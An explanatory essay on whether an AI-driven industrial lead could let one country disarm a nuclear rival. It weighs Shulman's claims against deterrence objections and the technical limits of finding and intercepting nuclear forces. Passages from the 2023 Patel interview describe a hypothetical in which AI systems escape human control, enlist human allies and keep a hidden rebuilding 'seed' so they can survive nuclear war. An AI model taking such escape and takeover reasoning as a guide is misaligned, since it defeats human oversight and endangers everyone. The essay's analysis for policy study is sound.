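# The nuclear second-strike objection to Carl Shulman's claim that AI could give one country a decisive advantage

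## Nuclear second strike and Shulman's argument that an AI lead could defeat it

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, has argued that a country one or two years ahead in AI-driven industry might be able to disarm a nuclear-armed rival. Critics reply that nuclear weapons able to survive a first attack would still deter the leading country, however large its lead.

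### How nuclear weapons survive an attack

Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation. A second strike is a country's nuclear retaliation after an enemy attacks it. It is "secure" if, after any attack, the country would still have enough weapons to do damage that the attacker would not accept. A disarming first strike, which strategists also call a "splendid first strike", is an attack meant to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. When two countries each have a secure second strike, neither gains by attacking first, a condition known since the Cold War as mutual assured destruction.

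The largest nuclear powers spread their weapons over several kinds of launcher, which survive in different ways. A missile silo is a reinforced shaft in the ground, and the enemy usually knows where it is. But an attacker has to land a warhead very close to each silo to destroy it, and the United States alone keeps about 400 missiles in silos. A government can also fire its silo missiles on warning of an attack, in the half hour or so that an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. Bombers are easy to destroy on the ground, so their crews take off on warning or scatter to other airfields in a crisis. A ballistic-missile submarine carries long-range nuclear missiles and survives by hiding at sea, and one boat can hold enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. Russia and China both have road-mobile launchers, which are trucks that carry and fire a nuclear missile and survive by moving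 and hiding.

All of these weapons depend on nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, sensors and communications a government uses to decide whether to launch and to give the order. An attacker who disabled this system might make the weapons useless without destroying them. Otherwise, the attacker would have to defeat every kind of launcher at nearly the same time, because a method for finding submarines would not stop a bomber already in the air.

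A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others, including nuclear-armed rivals. Some descriptions require less. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), includes an argument in which the term means "unrivaled dominance on the world stage", with competitors "greatly militarily outmatched". The United States greatly outmatches North Korea, yet any American plan to attack it has to account for its few dozen nuclear warheads. A lead is decisive in the stronger sense only if the leader could disregard those warheads.

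### From automated industry to military dominance

Shulman's argument starts with economic growth. In an ordinary economy, the size of the workforce limits industrial growth, because extra factories and tools lose value when there are too few people to work them. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman argued that AI could remove that limit. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human mental work.) Cheap AI labour would speed up invention. AI would also supply the control software that robots now lack, so robots could take over manual work. Factories, robots and computer chips could then make more factories, robots and chips, and the total stock would double at a regular interval until natural resources such as metals and sunlight ran short.

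The argument then depends on how long one doubling takes, which Shulman put at months. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, the first half of a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave Patel the example of the car industry, which makes more than 60 million vehicles a year. He estimated that if manufacturers converted those plants, they could produce the same mass of machinery as about a billion human-sized robots a year. At first, people would do the manual work, with an AI coaching each worker through a phone and headset. An industrial robot costs around $50,000. If it could do a skilled factory worker's job around the clock, it might produce a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year and repay its price in months.

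That is a financial return, which Shulman distinguished from the physical question of how long the system takes to build a copy of itself. A factory that must reproduce itself within a year cannot spread its cost over ten years, which he estimated raises capital costs about tenfold. He expected mass production, better designs and the disappearance of wages to offset this. He concluded that the doubling time would start below one year and then fall to a few months.

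In 2024 Shulman added that the best solar cells already return the energy used to make them in less than a year, and he thought further progress could bring an energy doubling time of about one month. As evidence that physics permits rapid copying, he noted that cyanobacteria can double in 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days.

Wiblin objected that larger and more complicated organisms reproduce more slowly, so an industrial economy might take years to double. Shulman accepted the trend but attributed it mostly to scarce food and the years young animals spend learning. Breeders who feed chickens without limit get enormous birds in six weeks, and a trained AI can be copied, so its copies don't have to learn its skills again. This answers the objection better for skills than for machinery. Shulman had told Patel that the machines that print advanced chips need thousands of parts from specialized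 suppliers, and that some of these parts have only one maker. No one has yet built an industrial system that copies all of its own parts, so a doubling time of months is an extrapolation.

Shulman acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that the vast majority of economists consider growth of this kind very unlikely, often because they expect the activities that AI improves least to hold back the rest. He thought it "more likely than not" that such a transition would clearly begin within 20 years.

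The arithmetic of the lead is simple. If a stock of machines doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is 2^(*t*/*d*) times its original size. Shulman's example was 12 doublings in a year, or one a month, which gives 2^12 = 4,096. Other doubling times give very different results:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4,096 times | about 16.8 million times |
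| 2 months | 64 times | 4,096 times |
| 3 months | 16 times | 256 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 16 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times |

The table also gives the industrial lead, the gap in output and equipment when one country's automated factories start multiplying before a rival's do. If the rival starts from the same size and grows at the same pace, but begins *L* months late, its stock is 2^((*t*−*L*)/*d*). The leader's stock stays 2^(*L*/*d*) times as large while both keep doubling, and the gap shrinks only when the leader runs into a limit. With a one-year delay, the ratio is 4,096 to 1 if industry doubles monthly and 4 to 1 if it doubles every six months. "Doubling in months" covers both cases, but a country outnumbered four to one is in a far better position than one outnumbered by thousands.

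Shulman used the figure of 4,096 for robots that a leading state might send to claim the Moon and the asteroids, not for weapons. On Earth, growth may reach its limit sooner. He put human energy use at about 10^13 watts and the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10^17. Capturing a tenth of that sunlight would supply some 2,000 times present use, or about eleven doublings from today's level. A robot industry that began as a small part of the economy could double more times before reaching that limit.

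Because factories make military equipment, Shulman expected its quantity to rise by the same orders of magnitude as industrial output, with far better sensors and guidance. Weapons that need no human operator can also be much smaller. He spoke of 100 billion drones the size of insects or mice, each able to act alone where an enemy jams radio signals.

In an early outline, Shulman and the researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011) argued that AI in drones and similar weapons would not by itself upset the balance between leading powers, because a state slightly behind could still use older weapons, including nuclear ones, to deter an attack. They saw the danger in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems design better AI systems at an accelerating rate. A rival only months behind could then be many generations behind in technology. They thought a gap that large was much more likely than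 a single-generation lead to let the leader "safely disarm" nuclear-armed rivals, but they gave no probability for either case.

### What Shulman said about nuclear weapons

Shulman described specific ways of defeating nuclear forces in two interviews, and the two conversations concerned different wars.

Shulman's 2023 remarks to Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, concern a scenario in which AI systems have escaped human control and are bargaining for human allies. He said that a hostile AI would need fewer allies if it could make each of them stronger, for example by interpreting sensor data better. He called hidden submarines an important part of nuclear deterrence and said that AI "may find where all those subs are", so that the AI's allies could strike them first. He also mentioned finding the trucks that carry mobile nuclear weapons, and cited India and Pakistan, where fear of a sudden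 disarming attack leads governments to move weapons around. He said that cyberattacks and newly built equipment would add to the effect.

In a 2024 interview for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin asked Shulman whether physical production would grow as dramatically as mental work, and Shulman himself brought up nuclear deterrence between states. If equipment had grown by enough orders of magnitude, he said, each opposing missile could face thousands or tens of thousands of interceptors, which are weapons that destroy incoming missiles or warheads in flight. There could be as many tiny drones, which "might go behind a rival's lines" to locate nuclear weapons and sabotage them in place. Against a country "maybe one or two years behind technologically", he said, "it might be no contest". By this he meant that the leading country could disable its rival's military without suffering or causing significant casualties,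 rather than emerge less damaged from a nuclear exchange.

The two sets of methods depend on different assumptions. Better analysis of sensor data depends mainly on software, and Shulman expected it to help the AI's allies fairly soon, before any large industrial expansion. Building tens of thousands of interceptors per missile would require that expansion first. If they worked, the methods together would threaten most of the launchers described above, since sensors could find hidden weapons, drones could sabotage weapons on land, and interceptors could stop any missiles the rival still fired. But Shulman did not present them as one war plan. The 2024 passage on interceptors and drones does not mention submarines, and the 2023 passage on submarines is about a hostile AI, which might not fear retaliation as a government does.

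Shulman also discussed rivalry between states in the 2023 interview, though without those technical details. He told Patel that a major power left out of the industrial expansion would be "helpless" before one that had gone through it. He predicted that distrustful governments would build robotic armies partly to be able to "neutralize any attack from their rivals".

Shulman qualifies nearly all his claims about nuclear weapons with "if", "can", "may" or "might". He also told 80,000 Hours that AI had not so far affected the great powers' ability to deter one another, and that the larger effects were a forecast.

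Shulman raised the danger as a reason for governments to make agreements early, not to recommend an attack. He argued that while nobody knows who will win the race, each bloc would probably dislike being militarily helpless more than it would enjoy having helpless rivals, so there should be deals that all of them prefer to racing. Such deals need verification and enforcement, which take years to set up, and he feared "a mad scramble" if governments noticed the stakes late. In 2023 he had told Patel that he used to avoid discussing some of these matters in public because he feared listeners would notice only the competition between states. By then he thought governments were close enough to the problem that silence would leave them confused about their own position.

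### The Gulf War comparison

In both interviews, Shulman used Iraq to illustrate how a technological gap affects battle. In 2023 he told Patel that the casualty ratio in the opening invasions of the two Iraq wars was "like 100 to 1". The next year he told 80,000 Hours that in the 1991 war it was "hundreds or 1,000 to 1". He was plainly speaking from memory. Coalition deaths in 1991 were in the hundreds and most estimates of Iraqi military deaths run to tens of thousands, so the lower figure is more accurate. He attributed much of the imbalance to guided weapons that reliably hit their targets, and stressed that the two sides were only a few decades apart in technology. If AI compressed decades of progress into a year, a country one year behind might be at a similar disadvantage.

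The Gulf War is good evidence that better sensors and guidance can produce a lopsided victory over a large conventional army. It is much weaker evidence about deterrence, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition could leave many Iraqi weapons undestroyed and still win with few losses. If an attacker destroyed 99% of a rival's 500 nuclear warheads, the exchange would be more lopsided than most of the Gulf War, but the rival would still have five warheads to use against cities. Coalition aircraft also had very little success in 1991 against Iraq's truck-mounted Scud missiles, the part of its arsenal most like a modern road-mobile launcher.

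Patel also objected that the Taliban and the Vietcong had beaten the United States with old weapons. Shulman answered that American technology had been sufficient in both wars to destroy "any fixed position", but that the United States had failed to suppress an insurgency under legal and ethical constraints. His reply is fair for guerrilla war but less convincing for submarines and mobile launchers, which governments built to avoid having a fixed position.

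### Similar arguments by other writers

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made much the same case in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He also used the Gulf War as a model of what a short lead in superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could do. The series describes a contest between states in which the leader could use sensors to locate the quietest submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones to infiltrate and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. Aschenbrenner thought this advantage would likely be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent in advance, while Shulman had said only that it might be.

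Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reached a related view in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They warned that a state with sole possession of superintelligence could gain a "strategic monopoly" and reorder world affairs on its own terms, and they compared its superiority to that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs. They expected a state that saw a rival seeking such a monopoly to sabotage the project before it could succeed.

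## The objection that surviving nuclear weapons limit any lead

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, have given the fullest recent statement of the objection. They set it out in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, and developed it in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, which 80,000 Hours published in March 2026.

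Neither the essay nor the interview names Shulman. The essay takes its example of the opposing view from Hendrycks and colleagues, but the objection applies equally to claims like Shulman's. Introducing the first part of Shulman's 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours warned that rivals with economies 10, 100 and then 1,000 times as large could disempower any country slow to join the AI expansion. Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that ratios like these already exist between nuclear powers, and that the country with the larger economy does not get its way.

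### Why a larger economy does not bring control

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI could give a country large economic and military advantages, but deny that these would let it dictate to a nuclear-armed rival. A government that can still destroy some of its attacker's cities can make the attacker lose more from conquest than it gains. Extra factories change this only if they produce a way to destroy, disable or intercept nearly all of the rival's weapons, which Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect to remain very hard even with advanced AI.

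They put the American economy at about 15 times Russia's and almost 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States has limited leverage over either government. The Russian figure uses market exchange rates, and adjusting for lower Russian prices brings the ratio closer to four. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that economic size alone does not bring control.

North Korea's example is a weaker answer to Shulman, who expected a leading country to use its output to build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. The United States has never tried to build defenses on that scale against North Korea. North Korea also withstood American pressure before its first nuclear test in 2006, helped by Chinese support and by artillery within range of Seoul, so nuclear weapons explain only part of its independence.

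Winter-Levy drew on the deterrence theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis to explain why the weaker side can hold out. Neither of two nuclear powers wants all-out war, but each can make it more likely, for example by putting its forces on alert. The outcome of a dispute then depends on which government will run the greater risk, and that is usually the one that cares more about the result. Winter-Levy called this a "balance of nerves" and contrasted it with the balance of power. The weaker side has more reason to stand firm when its territory or its government's survival is at stake, but the stronger side may still prevail on lesser matters. Winter-Levy said that nuclear deterrence limits how far coercion can go but does not rule out intense pressure or even war.

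Resolve depends partly on weapons, however. A government that expects to lose two cities can take more risks than one that expects to lose twenty. According to Winter-Levy, nuclear strategists have long disagreed about how much this matters. Most academics hold that if even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would get through, the attacker gains nothing that matters by destroying the rest. But American governments have long followed a policy of "damage limitation", which treats the difference between losing two cities and losing twenty as very important. Its supporters add that American threats to escalate become more credible if a rival believes the United States could limit the damage. If they are right, an industrial lead could shift the balance of resolve well before it made a complete disarming strike possible.

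Other writers also think the matter depends on whether second-strike forces survive. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) argued that AI's effect on stability between nuclear powers will depend fundamentally on those forces. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2025) concluded that the winner of the AGI race will not "rule the world" if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact. If AGI does break deterrence, they expected threatened governments to take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate, whoever was winning the race.

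Winter-Levy also doubted that technological superiority brings political control, citing the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Patel had raised the same defeats with Shulman, who told him in 2023 that AI would be "overwhelmingly strong" at suppressing insurgents because it could watch and listen through billions of smartphones. Shulman was describing a takeover by AI, but a government could use the same tools. Both wars were also attempts to govern a hostile population, but a country that had disarmed its rival could make demands without occupying it.

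### Restraint during the American nuclear monopoly

Even a government able to disarm its rival might choose not to. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders thought the public would not tolerate a preemptive nuclear strike, and that they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. He concluded that ethical, political and international norms often keep states from using all the power they have.

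American leaders also had military reasons for restraint. They had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by invading Western Europe. The monopoly was therefore not a decisive strategic advantage in the strong sense. But the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the episode is still some evidence that norms can restrain a government without nuclear deterrence.

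Restraint in the 1940s does not guarantee restraint later. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, attributes the absence of nuclear war partly to the slow pace of weapons development. It describes a scenario in which the United States acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. The essay argues that the United States would have been badly tempted to strike, and the Soviet Union badly tempted to strike before it could. New weapons in fact arrived gradually enough for each side to adjust. If AI brought them suddenly, leaders would face a temptation to strike that their predecessors mostly avoided.

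New weapons may also weaken the moral barrier to a strike. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Govind Pimpale (2026) pointed out that fallout from even a perfect Cold War strike would have killed tens of millions of people in the target country. Warheads that land within metres of their targets can be much less powerful, and Pimpale estimated that a strike with them might kill tens of thousands. He thought governments had shown they would accept that many deaths when starting wars.

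Winter-Levy pictured an attacker firing hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons. An attacker using Shulman's drones and interceptors would not need to set off any, so the taboo on nuclear use would restrain its leader much less. The leader would still fear whatever the rival managed to fire back.

### How sure an attacker would have to be

In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), a written summary of the interview, Rodriguez wrote that even a "95% effective first-strike capability" would not change the geopolitical stakes. The phrase could mean that an attack would destroy 95% of an arsenal or that it would have a 95% chance of destroying all of it. Rodriguez starts with the 5% of Russian or Chinese weapons that might survive, but then says that most leaders would not attack without 100% certainty, which is about the chance of destroying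 the whole arsenal.

An attack sure to destroy 95% of a nuclear arsenal is very different from one with a 95% chance of destroying all of it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads. The first attack would leave about 30, and China would very probably use some of those against the attacker. The second would leave none 19 times out of 20, but in the remaining case the attacker might face anywhere from one warhead to hundreds.

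An attacker that is likely to destroy any one launcher can still be very unlikely to destroy them all. Suppose a rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. To have a 95% chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance against each. Real outcomes would not be independent, because a sensor that detects one submarine will probably detect others of the same design. This correlation raises the chance of destroying every launcher, but it also means that one error could spare a whole class of weapons.

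David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formula for when a first strike pays. Let *p* be the chance that the strike destroys the rival's ability to retaliate, *V* the value of the prize, *D* the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails, and *I* the cost of attacking. The attacker gains *V* with probability *p*, suffers *D* with probability 1 − *p*, and pays *I* either way. Tan sets the value of waiting at about zero, so a strike pays when

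*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I* > 0, or *V* > [*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*]/*p*.

If attacking costs nothing in itself (*I* = 0), the prize has to exceed these amounts:

| Chance that the strike succeeds | Value the prize must exceed |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.1% of *D* |
| 99% | 1% of *D* |
| 95% | 5.3% of *D* |
| 90% | 11.1% of *D* |
| 50% | 100% of *D* |

So a leader with a 95% chance of success should strike if the prize is worth more than about a nineteenth of the damage from failure. A leader who thinks failure would end the country may believe no prize is large enough to justify the risk, while one who expects success to bring lasting dominance over the world may believe this prize is. Better technology can raise *p*, but the objection also depends on how leaders weigh *V* against *D*, which technology does not determine.

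Tan assumes that the attacker is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average result. Most governments would probably demand better odds than a risk-neutral attacker would when their cities were at stake. The assumption that waiting carries no expected loss has the opposite effect, because it can make a strike look less attractive than it would to a fearful leader. If a leader believed that waiting carried an expected loss *W*, perhaps because the rival might soon be able to disarm the leader's country, the threshold would fall to [*I* + (1 − *p*)*D* − *W*]/*p*. With *I* = 0 and *p* = 0.95, a *W* of 5% of *D* brings the threshold to zero, so fear alone could justify a strike.

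An attacker facing several nuclear-armed rivals would have worse odds. In another essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale counted a lead as decisive only if the attacker could disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once. If the attacker had an independent 95% chance of destroying each of three arsenals, its chance of destroying all three would be about 86%. The prize would then have to exceed about 17% of *D*.

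A leader would also have to estimate *p* without being able to test the attack beforehand. Lalwani asked Rodriguez to imagine telling the president that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. To act on that, the president would have to believe that the system had seen through every Chinese decoy and deception. Winter-Levy added that governments know what nuclear war looks like but can only guess how bad life would be if another state won the race to AGI. Both points favour caution. But deterrence depends on what a leader believes about the odds, so an overconfident leader might attack a rival whose weapons were in fact secure.

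*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives the objection some support, although its author expects AI to transform military technology. It argues that a large technological lead might make a disarming strike possible, but that success would be too uncertain to justify the risk.

Tan reaches a quite different conclusion about AGI. The paper is mainly about countries racing to deploy AGI, where a system that escaped control would harm the country that waited as much as the one that deployed it. The size of the catastrophe therefore does not affect the choice between leading and following. In a nuclear standoff, a government can avoid retaliation by not attacking, so greater potential damage does deter it. Tan also assumes that the winner of the AGI race would face no credible second strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani dispute that assumption, and Tan's formula cannot settle the disagreement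 because the chance of success is one of its inputs.

### Attackers who fear retaliation less

The objection assumes an attacker who would suffer badly from retaliation. Shulman told Patel in 2023 that mutually assured destruction might deter a hostile AI much less than it deters a government. Developers constantly create and delete copies of an AI during training, so he thought the resulting goals would probably not centre on the survival of any one copy. A group of such systems might accept a nuclear war if some copies and the means to rebuild survived. He imagined a "seed", a remote facility with enough equipment to make tools, then better tools, and eventually a whole industrial economy.

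In Tan's formula, such an attacker has a small *D*. If it valued the prize at ten times the damage from failure, and attacking had no other downside, a strike would be worthwhile at any chance of success above one in eleven.

Shulman acknowledged that, with present technology, the equipment for rebuilding would have to be very large, because making computer chips alone takes an enormous supply chain. To make it compact, the AI would first have to develop more advanced technology. Until then, a nuclear war would destroy the industry the AI depended on, so the threat of one should still deter it. Shulman also expected competing AI factions to have reason to avoid mutually destructive fights, since both sides would lose ground to any faction that stayed out.

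A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* extended the idea to countries, arguing that a country could disperse its AI infrastructure and restore lost systems from backups, making it less sensitive to retaliation. The essay's author replied that the size of the lead an attacker needs depends on what it values. A state that cares about its civilians is easy to threaten, so it would need to be able to win with almost no losses. An authoritarian government might accept greater losses and so attack with a smaller lead. The author also warned that if automation meant rulers no longer needed workers or soldiers, they would have less practical reason to protect the population.

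The argument is weaker for human rulers than for AI systems. Rulers can't restore themselves from a backup, and a rival can aim at whatever they value. In the later Cold War, American planners targeted the Soviet leadership and its bunkers partly because they doubted that threats to the population would be enough of a deterrent. A rival could not target an AI this way if it could not find the surviving copies.

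The LessWrong author thought such a ruler was more likely to seize resources or negotiate through brinkmanship than to launch a deliberate nuclear attack, and warned that even a minor dispute, such as one over a share of the Moon's surface, could lead to an accidental war. By Schelling's and Jervis's logic, a ruler willing to lose cities would also be very hard to face down in a crisis.

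## Whether AI could find the weapons, disable them or shoot them down

An attacker's chance of success depends on whether it can find a rival's weapons, block the order to fire them, or shoot down any missiles the rival still launches. Well before the debate about advanced AI, some scholars thought nuclear arsenals were less safe than most people assumed. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argued in 2015 that American intelligence had tracked submarines and mobile missiles far better than other academics believed. Winter-Levy, who recommended their paper to 80,000 Hours, said the American advantage was never large enough for a splendid first strike. In 2017 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that computers had weakened the two main ways of protecting a weapon. More accurate missiles had made hardened silos easier to destroy, and better sensors had made hidden launchers easier to find.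 Pimpale draws on their work but notes they did not closely examine the technologies for finding submarines.

### Submarines

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radar's radio waves almost immediately. Sound carries much further, so navies mostly search for submarines by listening. That has become harder as submarines have become quieter and shipping has made the oceans noisier. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. Tom Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) cites the accident as a sign of how hard nuclear submarines are to detect, even for each other. A navy can also send out pulses of sound and listen for echoes, but a submarine can hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can hear the echo, so it has time to leave.

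Submarines have not always been this safe. During the Cold War the United States laid microphones on the seabed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, a gap that Soviet submarines had to cross to bring American targets within range. In the 1980s longer-range missiles let the Soviet boats stay near home, and the US Navy followed them there. David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". This tracking is the best precedent for Shulman's suggestion that AI might locate a rival's submarines. But American attack submarines were then much quieter than Soviet missile submarines and could follow them unnoticed. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China.

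AI might help find submarines by combining many weak signals. A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and its wake can leave faint traces on the surface that satellite radar might detect. The engineer David Stupples argued, according to Asia Times, that AI could merge data from many sources and learn to predict where submarines will go. Combining sensors helps because their errors differ. If three kinds of sensor each raise a false alarm in one of every 1,000 patches of sea, and their errors are independent, all three will do so together in only one patch out of a billion. But if each has a 50% chance of detecting a real submarine, all three will detect it only an eighth of the time. Good software can do better than requiring all three sensors to agree, but there is still a trade-off between missed submarines and false alarms.

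The useful ranges are also short. Magnetic sensors typically detect a submarine from about a kilometre away. The signal falls with the cube of the distance, so doubling the range takes a sensor eight times as sensitive. Satellite lasers can penetrate the upper ocean, but not clouds. Stefanick adds that when false alarms become too dense, a tracking program can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. A defender can create false alarms cheaply, for example by playing a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

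Russia and China keep their missile submarines in defended waters near home, where aircraft, mines and seabed sensors threaten any hunter, so each side is searching for the other. If the defender is three times as likely in any given hour to detect the hunter as the hunter is to detect the submarine, the defender will detect the hunter first 75% of the time. American submarines instead rely on distance and have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in.

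Stefanick worked through a search in which ten American attack submarines hunt for five missile submarines across three million square kilometres. He assumed that each hunter detects anything within 10 km and that nobody tries to stop it. A moving submarine can enter water the hunters have already covered, so the chance of finding it keeps rising but never reaches 100%. The hunters would need about 180 days for a 95% chance of finding each submarine, and the chance of finding all five would then be 77%. With ten missile submarines, the chance of finding them all would be 0.95^10, or about 60%, if the searches were independent.

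The industrial growth Shulman describes would greatly shorten the search. Search time in the model is inversely proportional to the number of hunters, so a fleet 100 times as large would have a 95% chance of finding any given submarine in about two days. In under three days that chance would reach 99%, which gives about a 90% chance of finding all ten. But the model leaves out decoys, false alarms and defenders. It also stops when a submarine is first detected, while a real attacker would have to track every submarine until it could strike them all together.

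Stefanick calculated that a navy would need about 100,000 underwater drones, spaced 10 km apart, to follow American submarines across 10 million square kilometres. He considered this impractical, but an economy like the one Shulman describes could afford it. His other objection is that the drones must signal to one another to pass on the trail, and a submarine could probably hear a signal that carried 10 km. Drones one kilometre apart could signal more quietly, so an attacker could partly overcome this physical limit by building more of them, though it would need 10 million.

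Stefanick concludes that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable second-strike forces "over the next 20 years and beyond". Eli Sanchez reaches a similar view in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026). Of the technologies Sanchez examined, only AI analysis of passive sonar (listening without sending out pulses) improves detection, and it does so gradually.

However, Stefanick's forecast assumes that sensors and data processing improve at a similar pace on both sides, which is not the case in Shulman's scenario. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right about the general trend, but argues that AI could put one country many years ahead of the other. He thinks strong enough automation could make submarines trackable within two to four years. Much of the work would be software, which suits AI. He is least sure about manufacturing the sensors in large numbers.

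A sensor based on an unfamiliar physical effect would also make the forecasts wrong. Pimpale mentions neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits and that pass straight through seawater. They pass through detectors almost as easily, so he thinks the idea is unlikely to work.

### Mobile launchers

AI has a clearer advantage on land. Satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals produce more data than human analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures of them. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that software trained on such images could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search and then bombard. Sightings go out of date quickly. Five minutes after a satellite detects a truck that can drive at 60 km/h, the truck could be anywhere within 5 km, an area of about 80 square kilometres. After half an hour, the area is 36 times as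 large.

The countermeasures are mostly cheap. Lalwani, drawing on a paper by Thomas MacDonald, listed netting over roads and decoy trucks, and said that in a crisis a government could also attack the satellites. Faster trucks would help, because doubling their speed quadruples the area the attacker has to search. A country could do most of this without matching the attacker's AI.

More sensors would overcome some of these measures. Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and darkness, and more of them would mean shorter gaps between passes. Netting that hides a truck from above would not hide it from one of Shulman's insect-sized drones at the roadside. But the drones would have to travel deep into the rival's territory, report back undetected, and tell real launchers from decoys.

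Pimpale argues that an attacker might not need to track mobile launchers. Russia and China keep theirs in garrisons in peacetime and send them out when they raise their alert level, so a surprise attack would catch them at known locations. If he is right, mobile launchers protect a country mainly when it has warning of an attack.

### Command and control

The American nuclear command and control system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that cyberattack was the most plausible way for AI to weaken such a system, and the hardest to assess. Governments run several networks with different software, and they will use AI to defend them. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, so an attacker who knew where they were would still have to get through the rock.

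An attacker also can't safely test malicious software on the real network, because the other side might take the test for the start of a war. The attacker would have to practise on a model of a secret system that it only partly understands. Better AI could improve the model, but some of the missing facts would have to come from spying.

Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to fire. The Soviet Union built a system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, to allow retaliation after such an attack. Winter-Levy said it triggers retaliation automatically, while Pimpale says it passes launch authority to military officers and is reportedly still active.

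Both expect an attack on command and control to delay retaliation more than prevent it. Pimpale guesses that killing a country's leaders would delay its response by about ten minutes. That might be long enough to destroy missiles in their silos. But it would not stop a submarine whose commander already has instructions, and the attack would also kill the people who could surrender.

### Missile defence

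The last method is to shoot down whatever the rival manages to launch. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) divides a long-range missile's flight into three phases. In the first, the engines burn brightly for three to five minutes, so the missile is easy to see, but an interceptor must be nearby to reach it in time. The warheads and any decoys then coast through space, for 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea to the United States. The final phase begins when the warheads re-enter the atmosphere and lasts less than a minute.

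The United States has spent about $400 billion on missile defence over more than 65 years. The American Physical Society studied whether American defences could stop a single North Korean missile, or ten fired in quick succession. It judged that the defences' capabilities were low and would probably stay low for the next 15 years. It did not consider Russian or Chinese forces, which are larger and more sophisticated. The current system has 44 interceptors, and Pimpale puts each one's chance of hitting a warhead at 55%. Firing four at each warhead would raise the chance of a hit to about 96% if their failures were independent, but the system could then cover only 11 warheads.

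Golden Dome is the American plan for a much larger missile defence. President Trump announced in May 2025 that it would cost $175 billion and be working before the end of his term, Science News reported in *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle*. By October 2026 the Pentagon's estimate was $185 billion and the Congressional Budget Office's was $1.2 trillion, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026). The plan may require thousands of interceptors in orbit, and Scoles notes in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* that no such weapon exists yet. In August 2026 the head of the programme warned that it would probably end unless it received more funding, Aviation Week reported in *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*.

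The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes Golden Dome's stated goal as defence against rogue attacks and decapitation, meaning a strike on the country's leaders. Stopping a full Russian or Chinese attack would be a far larger task.

A country that had already struck first would have fewer warheads to stop. If a rival had 600 warheads, about the figure given earlier for China (Russia has several times as many), and 5% survived, the defence would face 30. A defence with a 90% chance of stopping each warhead would have only about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of stopping all 30. Adding interceptors improves the odds quickly. The table assumes that each interceptor has a 50% chance of success. The last column adds a 5% chance that all the interceptors share a flaw that makes them useless, such as an inability to recognize a new decoy.

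| Interceptors per warhead | Interceptors in total | Chance that at least one warhead gets through, if failures are independent | The same, with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 86% | 86% |
| 7 | 210 | 21% | 25% |
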